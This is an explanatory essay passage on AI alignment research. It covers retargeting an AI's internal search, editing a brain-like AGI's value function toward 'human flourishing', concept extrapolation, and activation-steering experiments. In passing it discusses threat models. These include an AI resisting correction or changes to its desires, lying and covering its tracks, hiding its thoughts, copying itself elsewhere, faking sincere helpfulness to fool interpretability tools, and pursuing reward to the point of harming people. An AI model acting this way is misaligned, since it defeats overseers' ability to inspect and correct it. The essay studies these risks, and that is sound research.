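Shah also doubts that the systems people care about will perform a retargetable search. An AI that can carry out 10¹⁵ operations cannot examine 10¹⁰⁰ plans and choose the best. It might compare ten plans, or a million, but then most of the work is generating good candidates. If a robot's plan generator only proposes cleaning routes, replacing the goal will make the robot choose the cleaning route that best suits the new goal.

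Wentworth replies that search need not mean trying everything. A standard algorithm called A* finds short routes by ranking each partial route by

distance so far + estimated distance remaining

The estimate is a *heuristic*, a shortcut that directs the search towards promising options. A robot can estimate the remaining distance by ignoring the walls and measuring a straight line. Suppose it has travelled 2 metres and its charger is 3 metres east and 4 metres north. The straight-line distance is √(3² + 4²) = 5 metres, so A* ranks the route at 2 + 5 = 7. If the destination changes to the kitchen, the robot can estimate the new distance the same way. Wentworth expects many heuristics, like this one, to depend on the environment and not on the goal.

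Shah then asked why training would preserve such generality in an AI with only one goal, when shortcuts specific to that goal would be more efficient. Wentworth answered that an AI breaks hard problems into subproblems and calls the same search on each of them. A robot heading to its charger, for example, may have to work out how to get around a chair and then over the edge of a rug. The search must therefore accept many different goals, and developers would replace only the goal of the outermost call. Shah found this architecture plausible and saw no very strong reason why retargeting would fail on it, but he still expected real systems to be more closely tuned to their training tasks and to rely less on search.

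Another commenter gives the example of Stockfish, a leading chess program that combines a search that can be retargeted with specialised knowledge of what wins chess games. If somebody changed its goal to having as many pawns as possible at some point in the game, its methods for judging who is winning would be useless, and its tables of perfect endgame play would have to be recomputed. Similarly, an AI retargeted to human values might know what those values are but still be bad at working out which actions serve them.

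Wentworth accepts that specialised systems can be faster at their own tasks, but he thinks the most dangerous AIs will be general. The commenter replies that general agents are also much better at some things than others. People can pursue almost any goal, for example, but they find it easier to seek status than to build large cubes of iron. The disagreement is therefore partly about competition. A retargeted AI that is inefficient at promoting human values could still do enough good if developers retarget every powerful AI, as one participant expects. If some developers don't, their AIs may outcompete the retargeted ones. The commenter thinks the gap between the two could be as large as the one between deep learning and the methods it replaced.

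The commenter also points out that a capable AI will build specialised tools, including other trained networks. It can easily train those tools to optimise something measurable, but if its goal is human values, it faces the same problem in aligning them that people faced in aligning the AI.

### Experiments with mazes and boxes

Small game-playing networks provide some evidence on both questions. In 2023 Ulisse Mini and colleagues studied a network that guides a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese had always been near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The researchers found eleven channels, grids of activations laid out roughly like the maze, that tracked the position of the cheese. They could draw the mouse towards other squares by editing these channels, but had only partial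 control over where it went.

The researchers redirected a trained agent without retraining it, which is retargeting on a very small scale. But the network had learned more than one goal, and editing the cheese channels replaces only one of them. Wentworth's three steps don't address this difficulty.

A study of the puzzle game Sokoban gives better evidence of planning than the maze experiment, which doesn't show that the network searches through plans. Sokoban players push boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a puzzle impossible to solve. In 2025 Thomas Bush and colleagues examined a network that had learned the game without a built-in planner or world model. They used probes to read from its activations which way it would later move and push boxes. The plan formed over several rounds of internal computation, resembling a search that worked forwards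 from the boxes and backwards from the marked squares. When they edited the plan, the network's behaviour changed accordingly.

A network can therefore learn to plan even if no one designed it to. The edits changed how the agent solved the puzzle, but its goal was still to get boxes onto marked squares. Retargeting would need a separate input that developers could change to make the same planner pursue a different goal, such as keeping the boxes away from those squares.

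### One goal or many

Shah asked whether somebody with perfect tools could retarget an adult human, and thought it would not be easy. Wentworth thought they basically could, though the result would be very different from an ordinary person. He gave the example of someone whose job included finding housing for 13 people with two days' notice, shipping books abroad by Christmas and writing moderation policies for a website. People take on such goals all the time and work out how to achieve them. Wentworth acknowledged that they spend most of their lives acting on habit and use this ability rather little.

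A critic in the comments on Wentworth's 2025 update imagines a much more demanding edit, one that would make a person prove the Riemann hypothesis, print the proof on every planet in the galaxy and then destroy all intelligent life, including themselves. The critic thinks a century of research might make it possible to get someone to work on a mathematical problem for ten minutes, but that over longer periods the person's habits, principles and relationships would take over again. On this view, people's ability to adopt temporary goals doesn't show that a mind stores its ultimate goal in one place.

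Another participant replies that people can also plan as if they had entirely different goals, and that these plans are not much worse than the ones they make for their actual goals. This suggests that the ability to plan is largely separate from a person's goals, at least for a short time. An edit might start this kind of hypothetical reasoning and prevent it from ending.

The critic imagines editing a person's mind so that they keep working on one problem in number theory during 50 years alone on an island. Sooner or later the person will ask why they are doing this. An edit that prevented them from asking would probably damage their ability to do mathematics, because a good mathematician constantly has to ask which questions are worth pursuing. After a few hours of thought, the critic became somewhat more optimistic about retargeting a mind towards a well-defined research problem. Human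 values remain a harder target because the edit has to last however much the AI develops.

### Editing what an agent values

Byrnes proposes a different edit in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like AGI* (2023). He expects AGI to come from learning algorithms similar to the human brain's, which he classes as model-based reinforcement learning. Such an agent would have a world model that produces thoughts and a value function that scores them. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), he explains that he expects programmers to build beliefs and desires as separate parts, whereas Wentworth expects training to produce one structure containing both. If Byrnes is right, developers would already know where the values are and would only have to find the concept.

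Byrnes begins with a person who hears someone they greatly admire say that the moon is wonderful. The person starts to love the moon and might collect moon-themed trading cards, volunteer for a lunar mission and oppose a villain who plans to blow up the moon. In Byrnes's account, the part of the brain that assigns value has changed, so any thought involving the moon becomes more attractive.

As a simple model, he suggests that a thought's value is a weighted average of the values of the concepts in it:

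value of thought = Σ (weight of concept × value of concept)

Suppose someone's thought of a moon poster is 0.6 "moon" and 0.4 "poster". If "moon" has a value of 10 and "poster" a value of 0, the thought scores 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so the moon poster has become attractive even though the value of "poster" hasn't changed.

The average gives the wrong answer for the thought of a villain blowing up the moon, because that thought also contains the moon. Byrnes suggests that the thought has two stages, one with the moon and one without, and that the drop in value between them makes it unpleasant. He is still unsure about the details. They would matter a great deal for an AI that values human flourishing, because a plan to end human flourishing also involves that concept.

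Developers would apply the same method to "human flourishing". An AI that has processed a lot of human language will have the concept, because it has to understand what people mean by the phrase. Developers would find the activations associated with the concept and give them an extremely high value, perhaps setting the value of everything else to zero. The AI would then prefer thoughts and plans that strongly activate the concept.

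Byrnes doesn't know what such an AI would do. Its concept would be a loose bundle of associations, and the value function would measure how closely a plan matches that bundle, which may differ from how much the plan would benefit people. For example, the AI might try to stop people from becoming transhuman, because "transhuman flourishing" is a poor match. He calls the plan mediocre because he hopes only for a future much better than today's world, and he is unsure even of that.

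If everything except human flourishing has a value of zero, the AI might not bother to recharge its batteries. It could reason that recharging will eventually help it promote human flourishing, and assign a high value to that combined thought. Byrnes considers this unrealistic for an agent with limited knowledge, which also needs to value useful steps directly. He would let the old values fade gradually while the agent learns to value whatever helps with the new goal. It might then come to value some of these steps for their own sake, because its code doesn't distinguish means from ends. He hopes the steps will always have less value than the goal they serve.

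An AI might also try to convince itself that people are flourishing when they aren't. Byrnes argues that it would reject this plan because it would judge it by its current values. Similarly, someone who loves the moon wouldn't choose to believe that a paper circle on the ceiling is the moon. A commenter objects that this works only if the person already knows what the moon is. Someone who has always taken the paper circle for the moon will protect the paper and see a correction as a threat to it. So an AI that judges plans by its current values would protect a badly chosen goal as strongly as a well-chosen one.

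### Picking out the right concept

Developers could look for the concept by showing videos to the AI and recording which neurons are active when someone says "human flourishing". But those neurons might represent people saying the words, or people saying them in a video. Byrnes accepts that this could ruin the plan.

Suppose an AI considers two plans. Building clinics is 0.7 "human flourishing", 0.1 "people saying 'human flourishing'" and 0.2 other things. Making everyone repeat the phrase all day is 0.9 "people saying 'human flourishing'" and 0.1 other things. If developers give a value of 10 to "human flourishing" and 0 to the rest, building clinics scores 7 and repeating the phrase scores 0. If they mistakenly give the 10 to "people saying 'human flourishing'", building clinics scores 1 and repeating the phrase scores 9. The two concepts might have been active together in almost every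 video, but the AI would still have a strong reason to find plans that contain much more of one than the other.

Byrnes would therefore study when the neurons are active and what they connect to before making the edit. The AI must also treat the real world, rather than videos, as real. This might require some training in a robot body, which could put its developers at a competitive disadvantage.

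He chose "human flourishing" partly because it is easier to recognise than the alternatives. Coherent extrapolated volition, what people would want after long reflection, is so abstract that he can't say what situation would match it. The activations most similar to it might represent philosophical blog posts. He also rejects another commenter's suggestion, "things that tend to increase the total subjective utility" of all sentient beings, because he thinks the edit needs a single concept and this thought has many parts.

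Another difficulty is that concepts about the AI's own intentions are hard to identify in its activations. Developers can at least use videos of people to find the activations for "human flourishing", but they might prefer the AI to value "I am being corrigible and helpful". To find the activations for that concept, they would have to observe the AI while it is sincerely helpful, and an AI that is helpful only for strategic reasons behaves in the same way. Tools that could distinguish sincerity from pretence would avoid this problem, but they would already solve much of the problem of deception.

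### Goals selected from learned knowledge

In 2024 Seth Herd grouped such plans under the name "goals selected from learned knowledge". Developers let an AI learn about the world, and then they choose its goal from what it has learned, instead of trying to express the goal as a reward from the start. Byrnes's plan applies this to an agent with a value function, and Wentworth's applies it to a search that emerges inside a network. Herd adds agents built around language models. Developers can state a goal for these agents in ordinary words because the agents' knowledge is already in that form.

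Herd considers these plans promising because they fit the kinds of AI that companies are likely to build and cost little extra. Developers could ask an agent with a value function to think about human flourishing, pause it, use interpretability tools to check that the concept is active, and strengthen the concept's connections to the value function. If the agent is less capable than people and confined to a secure environment, they could probably make several attempts. But Herd expects such an edit to produce only a loose initial alignment, and leaves open whether that would last in an agent that keeps learning and can modify itself.

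All these methods depend on timing. Developers can select the target only once the AI understands it, but they have to do so before the AI is both able and willing to deceive them, copy itself elsewhere or hide its thoughts. Byrnes hopes there will be a gap between these two points in which developers can make the edit. They might widen the gap by confining the AI, or by starting with passive training, in which it learns to predict data without acting. Editing repeatedly from early in training, as Wentworth suggests, would also reduce the danger, but the first edits would have to use concepts the AI had only half learned.

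Developers could easily miss the gap. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes assumes that someone has already built a powerful brain-like AGI, that it lies and covers its tracks when this serves its aims, and that its developers are only now asking for advice. Such an AI could mislead people trying to identify its concepts. Herd agrees that his approach is vulnerable to deception if the interpretability tools aren't good enough.

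Davidad would avoid the danger by keeping only the world model that AI modules had helped people write, and training a new policy in it. Nothing hidden in the modules' weights would carry over to the policy, although people would still have to check the world model for errors the modules had introduced. The two approaches can be partly combined, because the new policy's reward could refer to a concept in the world model, such as "virtue".

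### When the concept comes apart

Even a correct edit may not last, because the AI will keep learning. The AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) describes *concept extrapolation* as extending a concept sensibly to situations where things are different. For example, an AI that learns about special relativity has to extend its concept of "mass".

In Newton's physics, an object's mass is the same for every observer, and multiplying it by the object's velocity gives its momentum. In special relativity, no single quantity does both. An object with a rest mass of 1 kilogram that moves at 80% of the speed of light has the momentum one would expect of a mass of

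1 / √(1 − 0.8²) ≈ 1.67 kilograms

An AI with the goal of keeping the object's mass below 1.5 kilograms would now have to decide whether it had succeeded. The old concept doesn't determine the answer, because the people who formed it never had to choose one.

"Human flourishing" could split in a similar way. Health, pleasure, freedom and the approval of the people concerned usually go together closely enough for one concept to cover them. New technology might allow an AI to increase one at the expense of the others, for instance by using drugs to keep everybody permanently content. Byrnes admits in his 2023 plan that developers would have no control over how the AI then decides what it cares about.

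Wentworth hopes that natural abstractions will survive changes in an AI's lower-level theories. For example, people kept using the concept of temperature after learning that gases consist of molecules. But this helps only if the concept chosen as the AI's goal is a natural abstraction, and human values are among the more doubtful cases.

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes distinguishes two learning processes in a brain-like AGI. One updates the world model, as when someone learns that Kampala is the capital of Uganda without changing what they want. The other updates desires to match the reward function, as when someone tries a new activity, enjoys it, and wants to do it again.

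If developers leave the second process running after the edit, it will gradually replace the chosen goal with whatever earns the most reward. When human feedback is part of the reward, this might include kidnapping the families of the people who give the feedback. If developers switch the second process off, reward can no longer change the goal, but the first process still changes the concepts that make up the goal. They can't switch off the first process too, because an AGI has to keep learning about the world to do anything important. Byrnes suggests a partial restriction that keeps the desire for human flourishing from fading and any other desire from becoming comparably strong. This doesn't specify what the AI should do once the concept of human flourishing has split.

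The AI may also protect its goal without help from developers. A man who has spent years working towards nuclear disarmament wouldn't take a drug that made him content with the world as it is, because the project would then fail. Byrnes expects an AGI with long-term goals to resist changes to its desires for the same reason, at least by default. This resistance would keep later rewards from corrupting a well-chosen goal, but it would also make the AI resist correction if the developers had chosen the wrong neurons.

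These difficulties matter less for the language models available when Byrnes wrote his review of the *sharp left turn discourse*. He notes that such models accumulate knowledge only during training or within a context window, the limited amount of text they can process at once. Developers can therefore edit a finished model and test it before release, knowing that its weights won't change afterward. Byrnes designed his plan for AIs that would keep learning while they work, so testing them right after the edit would reveal little about their goals a year later.

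By 2025 he was more pessimistic about the plan than he had been in 2023. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), his review at the end of that year, his main complaint is that the plan seems to clash with continuous learning, new kinds of situation and concept extrapolation. He is also unnerved by a motivation system so unlike that of any agent that has existed. His alternative is to design a reward function inspired by human social instincts, such as compassion and the desire for approval. He sees severe problems with that too, because those instincts may produce kindness only in agents that live at human speed among others of similar power. He now places the two plans on a spectrum, according to how much rewards continue to shape the AI's desires.

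In 2026 Byrnes described himself as "much more pessimistic" about directly choosing an AI's desires than about the approach based on social instincts. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* he still has ideas for giving a brain-like AGI certain goals, but he thinks they would have to be simple concepts that are concrete, immediately measurable or related to people's feelings. He doesn't know how to install a complicated goal that people can describe only in words, such as "what an idealized version of us would want, if we knew more". Such a goal might guide an AI when the different things people mean by "human flourishing" conflict.

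## Steering concepts while a network runs

Wentworth and Byrnes want to give future AIs a lasting new goal. Researchers already make a smaller edit to existing networks, called *steering*. They strengthen or weaken a chosen concept by changing the network's activations each time it runs, without changing its weights. When they stop, the network returns to its earlier behaviour.

### Adding a direction

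To steer a language model towards flattery, researchers collect some answers that flatter the user and some that don't. They run all of them through the network, record the activations at one layer, and average each group separately. The steering vector is the difference:

v = (average activations with the concept) − (average activations without it)

While the model writes, they replace the activations h at that layer with

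h + αv

where α is the strength. A negative α weakens the concept.

Suppose the layer contains only two numbers. If the averages are (3, 1) with flattery and (1, 1) without it, then v = (2, 0). With α = 1.5, the activations h = (0, 2) become

(0, 2) + 1.5 × (2, 0) = (3, 2)

The first number, which tends to be higher in flattering answers, rises from 0 to 3. The second stays at 2, because its average was the same in both groups. Real layers contain thousands of numbers, and v usually changes most of them a little. v also reflects any other difference between the two groups. If the flattering answers were longer, adding v would tend to make the model's answers longer too.

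Researchers choose the layer and the strength by trial and error. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tried every layer on a set of validation questions. The best layer was nearly the same for many behaviours, so they used layer 13 of one model and layer 21 of another throughout. They suggest that each layer works at a different level of abstraction, and that steering works best at the layer whose level matches the concept. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tried 14 strengths for each concept, chose the best on half of their test instructions and reported results for the other half. A higher strength always made the model follow instructions less well, so the best value is a compromise.

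### Other ways to steer

Early experiments took the steering vector from a single pair of prompts. *Contrastive activation addition* uses hundreds of pairs to average out the noise. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), which introduced the method, adds the vector at every position after the user's prompt. In the version Tan and colleagues describe, the two prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question but end with different answers. The researchers randomise whether "A" or "B" stands for the behaviour they want, because otherwise the vector might represent the letter "A" instead.

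Another method sets a feature of a sparse autoencoder to a fixed value. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, rewrite the activations as features, change one of them, convert the result back, and restore whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct. If the feature has strength f and direction d, and they set its strength to α, the whole procedure comes to

h + (α − f)d

Suppose α is 10. The edit changes nothing where the feature already has a strength of 10, and adds 8d where it has a strength of 2. Contrastive activation addition would add the same amount in both places.

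The best-known early demonstration was Golden Gate Claude, which Anthropic briefly opened to the public in May 2024. The company had fixed a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at a very high value in one of its models. The model mentioned the bridge in conversations about other subjects and sometimes claimed to be the bridge.

Researchers can also remove a direction. If u is the steering vector scaled to a length of 1, they replace h with

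h − (h · u)u

In the two-number example, u = (1, 0), so (3, 2) becomes (0, 2), while (0, 2) stays the same. Subtracting 1.5v would instead turn (0, 2) into (−3, 2), which pushes the activations away from flattery even when they contained none.

Some newer methods train the edit instead of taking a difference of averages. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which learns one direction used both to detect a concept and to produce it. *HyperSteer* (2025) trains a second network to turn a written instruction, such as "use C++ syntax", into a steering vector. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) describes FLAS, in which a network learns how to move activations depending on their current values, so the edit can vary.

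In 2025, work on *persona vectors* extended steering to training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an automated procedure for finding these vectors. The procedure starts from a written description of a character trait, finds the difference in average activations with and without the trait, and keeps the vector from the layer where steering has the strongest effect. Developers can use such a vector to monitor the trait or suppress it in a finished model. They can also add it during further training to stop the model from acquiring the trait.

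Adding a flattery vector during training might keep a model from learning to be more flattering. Suppose flattery has a strength of 1 in the model's activations, and developers want to train it on useful answers that also happen to be flattering. If the data fit best at a strength of 4, training will tend to change the weights to supply the missing 3. If the developers supply the 3 with the vector instead, the weights don't have to change in that direction to fit the data. When training ends, the developers stop adding the vector, and the strength should return to about 1.

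### Policies, value functions and world models

The effect of steering an agent depends on which part of it researchers steer. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner might have a separate policy, value function and world model, each of which uses a concept of the charger.

If the robot's designers strengthen "charger" in the policy, the robot will tend to drive as it normally does when it goes to recharge. It may keep turning left in the hall even if someone has moved the charger. Strengthening the concept in the value function raises the score of plans that involve the charger, so the planner searches for ways to get there, including routes the robot has never taken. Editing the world model could change where the robot represents the charger as being, so that it drives to the wrong place even though its goals have not changed.

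Of the three edits, only the one to the value function gives the robot a new goal. The edit to the world model gives it a false belief. Editing a world model can still be useful, for example to correct a mistaken belief or to find out what the robot would do if the stair gate were open.

A language model doesn't divide neatly into these parts, because the same activations help to represent the subject, the user and the next word. When Anthropic's researchers replaced "France" with "China" inside Claude, the model answered as if the question were about China. That replacement is most like an edit to a world model, while adding a flattery vector is more like an edit to a policy. Researchers usually have to infer which kind of edit they have made from how the model behaves.

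### Steering robots

Robots offer a more direct test because they are judged on whether they complete a physical task. *Vision-language-action models* are policies that convert camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) changed the behaviour of two such models, one in simulation and one on a physical robot arm, without further training.

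It is easier to steer a robot's movement than to make the robot succeed at its task. In *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), steering at a fixed strength increased the height of a robot's movement but did not produce a high success rate. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) points to a possible obstacle. Probes decoded the link between words and the scene with over 99% accuracy, so the fault lay later, in the part of the network that produces actions.

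*World action models* predict future video as well as the robot's actions, so they are part policy and part world model. They often fail when someone moves the camera, changes the gripper's starting position or adds noise to the image. In *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control*, Hong, Skifstad and colleagues (2026) recorded activations for normal and disturbed versions of the same scene. They used the difference between the two sets to push the activations in disturbed scenes back towards normal.

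They compared a fixed steering vector with a feedback method, which measures how strongly the "normal" feature is present, corrects only the shortfall, and penalises large corrections. If the target strength is 6, for example, the method intervenes much more at a strength of 1 than at 5, and not at all at 6. The table gives the average share of simulated tasks that the robots completed.

| Model and disturbance | No steering | Fixed vector | Feedback |
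|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Policy, camera moved | 46% | 49% | 59% |
| Cosmos-Policy, gripper moved | 61% | 63% | 73% |
| Cosmos-Policy, noisy image | 27% | 67% | 59% |
| DiT4DiT, gripper moved | 66% | 66% | 72% |
| DiT4DiT, noisy image | 16% | 43% | 49% |
| LingBot-VA, camera moved | 48% | 41% | 51% |
| LingBot-VA, gripper moved | 72% | 72% | 75% |
| LingBot-VA, noisy image | 59% | 38% | 56% |

The standard errors are about 4 or 5 percentage points, so several of the smaller differences could be chance, but the large gains on noisy images are not. Steering hardly helped LingBot-VA, and a fixed vector made it clearly worse on noisy images. Hong and colleagues had expected steering to work poorly on this model because its activations for normal and disturbed scenes overlapped. They checked for overlap after reducing the activations to three dimensions, since with thousands of dimensions and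 few examples, some flat boundary will always separate the two groups.

A vector from one task often worked on others, but only within groups of tasks that the researchers had found to share a representation. They know of no interpretable way to predict which tasks will share one. They measured whether the robots completed the tasks, not whether the predicted video became more accurate, so steering may have improved the models' representation of the scene, their choice of actions, or both.

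### Moving an object inside a world model

A *JEPA* (joint-embedding predictive architecture) is closer to a pure world model. It predicts its own internal representation of the next image instead of the image itself. In *A weekend trying to teleport objects in Yann LeCun's world model*, the blogger orikabeli tried to move objects in the representation of LeWM, a small JEPA with 15 million parameters. In the simulated task Push-T, an arm pushes a T-shaped block across a flat surface.

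orikabeli aimed to change the represented position of either the arm or the block without changing anything else. To measure this, they trained separate networks to read the positions and the block's angle from the representation, then tested the edits on ten images. The best steering vectors moved the represented arm by 60 to 340 pixels while the scene stayed coherent. These vectors came from a regression on the arm's position and worked better than vectors computed as a difference of averages.

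No method moved the block without moving the arm by nearly as much. In the training data, the block moves only when the arm pushes it, so the network never had to represent the two movements separately. Steering with sparse autoencoder features failed for both objects. Of the five features that best predicted the block's vertical position, three mainly tracked something else.

A probe could recover much of the block's horizontal position from the first layer, but edits began to work selectively only near the end of the image encoder. Work on Othello-GPT had also shown that researchers need to test edits as well as probes. The LeWM experiment was informal, used one small model, and changed only the representation of the current image. It did not test what LeWM would predict next from the edited scene.

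*I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) includes this next step for another JEPA. Its experiment changes one number in the representation of a simulated arm, runs the changed state through the model's learned rule for what happens next, and converts the prediction into an image:

predicted next state = T(edited state, action)

The predicted changes matched a dependence the model had learned between two of the numbers. This is closer to testing a hypothetical with a world model than decoding the edited state alone is, but a consistent prediction may still be wrong about the real arm.

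The problem with the block reflects a general limit on learning from observation. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) explains that a predictor can learn that two events tend to occur together without learning what would happen if someone changed only one of them. *Do-JEPA* (2026) starts from the premise that interventions can identify hidden causes that observations leave ambiguous.

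Developers could therefore add images in which the arm and the block appear in independent positions, or change the training task. *Causal-JEPA* (2026), for example, hides whole objects during training, so the model has to infer each one from the others. orikabeli suggests repeating the steering experiment on such a model. The same difficulty could affect alignment, since "people are flourishing" and "people say they are flourishing" may be as hard to separate as the block and the arm.

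### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

For language models, the obvious alternative to steering is to ask. AxBench compares the two on 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in each of two Gemma models from Google. Wu and colleagues gave each model ordinary instructions and tried to work a concept into its answers. Another language model then rated whether the answer included the concept, whether it addressed the instruction and whether it was fluent. Each rating is 0, 1 or 2, and the overall score is their harmonic mean:

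score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but a single 0 makes the whole score 0. An answer that describes the Golden Gate Bridge well but ignores the question therefore scores 0.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether each method can detect the concept in a passage. The detection score in the table is the chance that the method ranks a passage with the concept above one without it. *LoRA* trains a small set of extra weights, while *LoReFT* trains a small edit to the activations.

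| Method | Detection (at most 1) | Steering (at most 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Fine-tuning with LoReFT | – | 0.74 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | – | 0.62 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| Difference of averages | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| Linear probe | 0.94 | 0.10 |

The linear probe was among the best methods for detecting concepts but among the worst for steering. The direction that best separates two groups of activations is not necessarily the one that makes the network write about the concept. Prompting has an advantage at steering because developers trained these models to follow written instructions. Its lead was largest on the bigger model, where it scored about 1.07.

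Later work found that Wu and colleagues had underrated sparse autoencoders. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) reports that choosing features by their effect on the model's output nearly tripled the original score. Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched features to users' tags on forum posts and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. For several forums, their method performed nearly as well as LoRA, though still worse than prompting.

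Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags, so their scores apply to concepts for which the autoencoder has a good feature. Someone who wants to steer towards human flourishing cannot switch to another concept that has a better feature. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than for products.

The steering method in *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) overtook prompting on part of the benchmark. It trains the edit to imitate the changes a prompt causes in the activations. The paper reports the best scores so far on one layer of each Gemma model. The gain came from answers that included the concept more fully, but on the smaller model the answers also became noticeably less relevant to the instruction.

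How well steering works also depends heavily on the target concept. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) applies the AxBench score to six levels of thinking that teachers use to classify tasks. Its method scored 1.40 for "evaluate" and 0.76 for "create". Every method it tested scored below 0.51 for "remember", which requires the model to suppress its tendency to elaborate.

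Steerling-8B should be easier to steer because its named concepts contribute directly to the choice of words. *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) reports a test by the model's developer that added each of 100 concepts to 20 prompts. The average concept score rose from 0.015 to 0.783, and the text kept 84% of its original quality score. These scores cover two qualities instead of AxBench's three, so they don't show that Steerling-8B does better than the Gemma models. Nguyen also gives no comparison with prompting on the same task.

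### Inputs that move the wrong way

The average effect of steering can hide large differences between inputs. Tan and colleagues measured these differences on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions about the behaviour and personality of AI assistants. For each question, they calculated the model's preference for the target answer at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line to the results. A steep upward slope means that steering works well.

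For nearly half the questions in some sets, the vector lowered the probability of the answer it was supposed to encourage. Much of the variation in some sets depended on whether the target answer was "A" or "B", or "Yes" or "No", even though the researchers had balanced these labels when making the vectors. For example, a vector for one kind of corrigibility worked better when the corrigible answer was "B".

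Tan and colleagues then changed the prompts to ask for more or less of the behaviour. Vectors that worked well with the original prompts usually worked with the changed ones too, with a correlation of 0.89 for a Llama model and 0.69 for a Qwen model, but steering was weaker on average. Vectors also tended to carry over less well when the model's unsteered behaviour differed more between the original and changed prompts, though this relationship was fairly weak. This could be a problem for developers, who may want to steer a model because a new situation makes it behave differently.

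Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, investigated why steering is unreliable, using 36 sets of questions of the same type. Steering was more reliable when the differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions. If one pair gives the difference (2, 0) and another gives (0, 2), their average is (1, 1), which matches neither. Steering also worked better when the examples with and without the behaviour were well separated along the vector. Braun concludes that a single direction is often too simple to capture how a network represents a behaviour. Developers can use these findings to spot likely failures with little computation before they steer, but the findings don't identify a better method.

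### Correcting a model that has the information

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested steering in two language models using 400 descriptions of medical cases. Of these, 144 involved a hazard such as an overdose or a dangerous drug interaction. Qwen 2.5 7B recognised only 65 of the hazards, yet a probe on its activations ranked a hazardous case above a harmless one 98% of the time.

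The probe's success may have come partly from detecting the source of each case rather than its medical content. About 92% of the hazardous cases came from a set written by doctors, while 73% of the harmless ones came from real patients' messages. A probe that used only the source would score about 83%. Even so, the activations probably contained useful information that did not appear in the answers.

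The researchers tried to use that information by steering Qwen towards the activations of hazards it had recognised. At a strength of 1, steering corrected 5 of the 79 missed hazards, while a random vector corrected 7. Steering also reversed 5 of the 65 correct answers. At a strength of 10, it corrected 19 missed hazards and reversed only 4 correct answers, but three-quarters of the missed hazards remained.

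Fixing the values of sparse autoencoder features changed none of these answers. This is weak evidence about sparse autoencoders in general, because Basu and colleagues trained theirs on activations from only 400 cases. Their autoencoder used about 1,455 features at a time, compared with about 10 in Jørgensen and Hansen's autoencoders.

The results for Steerling-8B cast more doubt on steering named concepts. On the cases written by doctors, the best edit to hazard concepts, which oddly suppressed them, corrected 17 of 85 missed hazards but reversed 25 of 47 correct answers. Suppressing random concepts corrected 26 and reversed 29, so choosing concepts by name made no detectable difference. Steerling-8B was not trained to follow instructions, so a medical questionnaire is an especially hard test for it.

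A comment on Seth Herd's *Goals selected from learned knowledge* says that steering papers usually achieve around 70% accuracy on behaviours outside their training examples. The comment cites no paper, and the published measurements don't support a general figure. Tan and colleagues report slopes, AxBench reports a score from 0 to 2, and Basu and colleagues count corrected answers. Anthropic's concept swaps succeeded in 70% of trials on one set of questions, but that result was published more than two years after Herd's post.

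A success rate with steering is also hard to interpret without the rate before steering. With feedback steering, Cosmos-Policy completed 73% of tasks after the researchers moved its gripper, but it had completed 61% without steering.

### Whether steering changes a goal

Most of these experiments change what a model writes about or how it writes. Wu and colleagues took their concepts from an automatically labelled list that leans towards particular words and phrases, and they rated answers of at most 128 tokens. If a model keeps mentioning a bridge for a paragraph, its topic has changed, but this doesn't show that it has a goal involving the bridge, such as protecting it.

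A goal should produce different actions in different circumstances. If steering has given a robot vacuum cleaner the goal of reaching its charger, the robot should go to another room when the charger is moved there, find a way around a closed door, and give up other things to reach it. If steering has only made the robot turn left more often, it will fail at least one of these tests. The mouse in the maze experiment comes closest to passing them, though researchers could only partly control it.

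Several of Tan and colleagues' question sets concern goals, including whether an AI would accept correction (corrigibility) or prefer a reward now to a larger one later. The corrigibility set was one of the easiest to steer. But the model only had to choose between two written answers, and choosing the answer that approves of correction is different from accepting a correction that interferes with a task. Persona vectors represent broader traits, such as flattery, that can affect a whole conversation. But a trait is a manner of acting, so two equally polite assistants can still work towards opposite results.

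The robot experiments measure actions, but Hong and colleagues kept the task the same throughout their tests, and steering helped the robots perform it. None of these experiments edits a value function as Byrnes proposes, so his plan remains largely untested.

Adding a direction to the wrong part of an agent could have the opposite effect from what developers want. Suppose they find the direction that represents "the floor is clean" and add it to a cleaning robot's world model. The robot will then represent the floor as already clean, and may return to its charger without cleaning. Adding the same direction to the value function would make the robot clean more. Likewise, strengthening an AI's representation of human flourishing might make it work harder to help people, or conclude that they no longer need help.

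## What steering can damage or hide

Steering a language model to be more polite may also make it agree with more false claims or get worse at arithmetic. Developers who steer a model to test it may draw the wrong conclusions, because the steered model isn't the one they plan to release.

### Side effects

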